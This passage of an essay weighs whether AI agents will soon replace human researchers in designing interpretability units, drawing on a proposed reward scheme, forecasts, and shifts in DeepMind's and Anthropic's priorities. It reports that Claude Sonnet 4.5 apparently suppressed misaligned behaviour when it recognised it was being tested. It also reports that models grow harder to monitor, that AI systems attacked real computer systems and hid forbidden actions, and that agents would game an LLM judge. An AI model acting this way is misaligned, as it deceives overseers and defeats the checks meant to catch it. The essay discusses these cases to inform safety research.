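Anthropic's own data on open-ended work give some support to the same conclusion. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding sessions, as judged by another copy of Claude, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But "open-ended" here means that nobody had specified the solution. In Anthropic's example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag in about two hours. Claude could check its answer by whether the jobs still crashed.

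Agents might not need better judgment if researchers could turn the design of units into a task with a checkable score. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* describes how this might work:

1. One agent invents a way of interpreting networks and applies it to a target model. It never sees the tasks on which it will be scored.
2. A second agent attempts those tasks twice, first without the interpretation and then with it.
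3. The first agent's reward depends on how much the interpretation improved the second agent's results and how much computing it saved.

In symbols, the reward is the average over held-out tasks *t*

$$R = \mathbb{E}_t\left[R_t(\Delta P_t,\, \Delta C_t)\right]$$

where Δ*P* is the gain in performance and Δ*C* the saving in computing. The cost of producing the interpretation doesn't count against it, because one interpretation serves all the tasks.

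One possible task is to predict which of several training examples would improve the model most. Another is to estimate how well the model could do with the best possible prompt. Finding the correct answers by trial and error takes a lot of compute, but researchers can do it once and reuse the results. The author expects about 25 tasks to be enough and rules out using a language model as a judge, since agents would learn to exploit its biases.

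This reward isn't defined in terms of features, circuits or any other unit. An agent that divided the network in an entirely new way would score well if its division helped. Neither SynthSAEBench nor the share of variance explained allows this. The plan is the best answer so far to the objection that nobody can score a new unit, but it hasn't been carried out yet.

The essay also gives rough probabilities for what would happen if agents trained this way far outperformed human-developed methods:

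| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Complete decompilation into parts that match human concepts | 5% |
| New general kinds of part that explain much of the model's performance | 35% |
| Separate tools for separate tasks, with little insight that people could build on | 25% |
| Methods that study only behavior do better than interpretability | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

These are one person's guesses, but they distinguish the two meanings of "viable". Agents would provide a general new unit only in the first two outcomes, which have a combined probability of 40%. People could hope to study and judge such a unit, although the author thinks absorbing its lessons could take more than a year. In the third outcome, people would have good tools that they could test but not learn from. In the fourth, the winning agent would get a perfectly good score without looking inside the network at all.

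### The case for a long future

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They also call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take the automation of AI research seriously. Their view is therefore compatible with every result on verifiable tasks so far, including the proofs of 2026.

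Their argument applies to units of analysis. If models improve mainly on tasks where a computer can reward them, then their ability to complete longer tasks or speed up a training script is weak evidence of whether they can choose the units for explaining a network. Rapid progress on the rewarded tasks could even widen the gap, as laboratories put more effort into skills they can train. Imbue, whose product Catalyst searches for theories, has said that agents still struggle to establish new abstractions.

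Kapoor and his co-authors also think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what AI can do. Interpretability researchers took years to move from neurons to features and are now arguing about whether to move back. If an agent proposed an excellent unit in 2027, people could still take years to adopt it. Until they did, human-led design would continue in practice, even if it was no longer the best way to find units.

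Anthropic, too, concedes that progress could stall. It says the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more computing and data, and might require a new idea on the scale of the transformer. The company considers a stall unlikely because everything it can measure has kept improving, but nobody has measured the ability to propose a good unit.

Although the two sides predict different dates, both expect fast progress wherever a computer can check the answer. For units, they disagree about whether someone can build a score like the one in the essay, and whether a high score would mean that a unit was good. Interpretability has better prospects here than most open-ended research because agents can test their ideas on the network itself. The essay's author doesn't extend the argument to topics such as corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let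 people correct it), where researchers still have to turn a vague idea into something measurable. The author also doubts that, even in interpretability, a method trained on short inputs would find the structures behind a model's long-term goals. Some human proposals could stay useful for those cases.

### Evidence that would move each side

A successful test with a withheld unit would be the strongest evidence that human-led design will end soon, particularly if the agents were told neither the fault nor the question that led people to the unit. A working version of the essay's reward would also count if the winning method divided the network into parts nobody had proposed and kept its advantage on new models. An AI-designed evaluation that METR's staff wanted to use would be weaker evidence but could come sooner.

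The long view gains support if models' horizons keep growing but their judgment doesn't improve. Suppose that a model in 2028 has a horizon of 1,000 hours on software tasks but still abandons good hypotheses after a few small tests and can't tell strong proposals from weak ones. It would then be hard to maintain that judgment comes automatically with general ability. If judgment scores instead rose with the horizon, but a year or two behind it, the short view would be wrong only in expecting the change too early.

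Another famous theorem should change neither side's view much, because it would confirm what both already believe. A rise in the share of research that Claude "leads" would be informative only if Anthropic also recorded who proposed the question and the unit.

The AI Futures Project's forecast will have been wrong about the date if the best human researchers are still hard to replace at the end of 2027 and there has been no deliberate slowdown. The long view is harder to refute because it doesn't include a date.

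### Laboratories that no longer want a complete decomposition

Human-led design could also fade because laboratories stop asking for new units. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether it is just giving up, and accepts that, strictly speaking, it is giving up on complete reverse engineering.

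The team bases this view on experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and reduced their reconstruction error, but couldn't say what a lower error meant or how low it had to be. It learned more by trying SAEs on practical tasks, where they often did no better than simpler methods. The team also lists obstacles to any complete account of a network. For example, when researchers remove one part, other parts tend to compensate.

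The team's favorite example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The model's rate of misaligned behavior in tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it recognized that it was being tested. When Lindsey's team subtracted from the model's activity a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Directions are a very old kind of unit, and the best one here came from a very simple method, contrasting a single pair of prompts. Directions from SAEs did not beat it, although researchers had hoped to use better units for this job.

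Under the new approach, researchers validate their work on a "proxy task", a practical test that tracks progress toward a larger safety goal. Exploratory projects get a fixed period, ideally two weeks, to find something that passes such a test. Two weeks of full-time work is about 80 hours, near the low end of the 40-to-1,000-hour estimate for a new paradigm. The team allows extensions and says that work with slower feedback needs longer, but a rule like this would probably end work on many new units early.

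One commenter argued that the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to justify in advance, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of a theory they had not yet invented. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected science may produce the largest discoveries and thinks some of the field should pursue it. But it expects too many researchers to choose such work anyway, because they enjoy it.

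Anthropic's team followed a year later. Since its priorities update of December 3, 2026, it has favored research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models are becoming harder to monitor by reading what they write. Besides Claude Mythos 5.2, Lindsey cites GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning OpenAI found harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why.

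Automation is a small part of the update. 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese account of the update, reports that research agents have made early progress in locating model components connected with alignment problems. That is a search for instances of known units, which is level 3. The account also reports that methods for monitoring a model's internal activity are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

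Neither laboratory cites agents' improvement at designing units among its reasons. DeepMind's team counts agents that carry out its investigations among the field's successes, but it attributes the change of direction to the difficulty of the original goal.

### Why less human work on units would be a false sign

The laboratories' changes of priority would lead people to propose fewer units even if agents had never proposed one, so a future decline would not by itself show that agents have replaced people.

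The share of new units proposed by agents is an especially misleading measure. Suppose that in one year people propose ten units and an agent proposes one, a share of about 9%. Two years later, most laboratories have moved to monitoring, and people and agents propose one unit each. The agents' share is now 50%, although they have done no more than before. In a real handover, the number of agent-proposed units that pass tests set in advance would grow, and laboratories would still be using new units in their work.

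DeepMind's team gives extra weight to the possibility of artificial general intelligence within two to five years, so it prefers research that pays off in that time. People who expect AI to be very capable soon have a reason to stop designing units before any agent can take over. That expectation alone would then cause a decline in human work that seems to confirm it.

Giving up on a full list of a model's parts reduces the demand for units but doesn't end it. Lindsey's update leaves room for basic science and for describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction, and a new level of description may need new units. Anthropic published both the J-space and natural language autoencoders in 2026, the year its priorities shifted. Neither offers a complete decomposition, yet both are useful for examining what a model represents but doesn't write down.

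### Where to spend effort now

If human-led design of units is likely to end soon, people should prepare to judge the units that agents propose. They could build held-out tasks of the kind the essay describes, keep some of them secret, and set aside a few unpublished units for testing agents. Agents may soon produce more proposals than anyone can examine, and it will be too late to agree on fair tests once people favor particular proposals. A human project to develop a new unit would make sense if it could produce results within a year or two, or if it served a purpose that the automated score doesn't measure.

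If human-led design of units will last a long time, it makes sense to keep supporting the people who design them, with agents running the experiments. It also makes sense to train new researchers, because the field will need experienced people in the 2030s and can't produce them quickly. Laboratories that expect human-led design to last should be careful about handing all the routine work to agents, since junior researchers may learn which results to trust partly by doing that work.

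If complete decomposition is the wrong goal, the first step is to choose a practical problem and try the simplest tools on it. DeepMind's team would develop a new method only after the standard ones had failed on a well-chosen task. Researchers interested in new units could publish a list of tasks on which every existing tool failed, which would show both people and agents where a new unit is needed.

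If people stop designing units and agents turn out to be unable to take over, the field loses years and some of its expertise. If people continue and agents overtake them in 2027, the field loses roughly a year of those researchers' work. The first loss is larger, which favors keeping some human-led design going even if agents will probably overtake people soon. The main argument against doing so is that the same researchers could be building monitors for models already in use, and a year of their work matters a lot if dangerous systems are only a year or two away.
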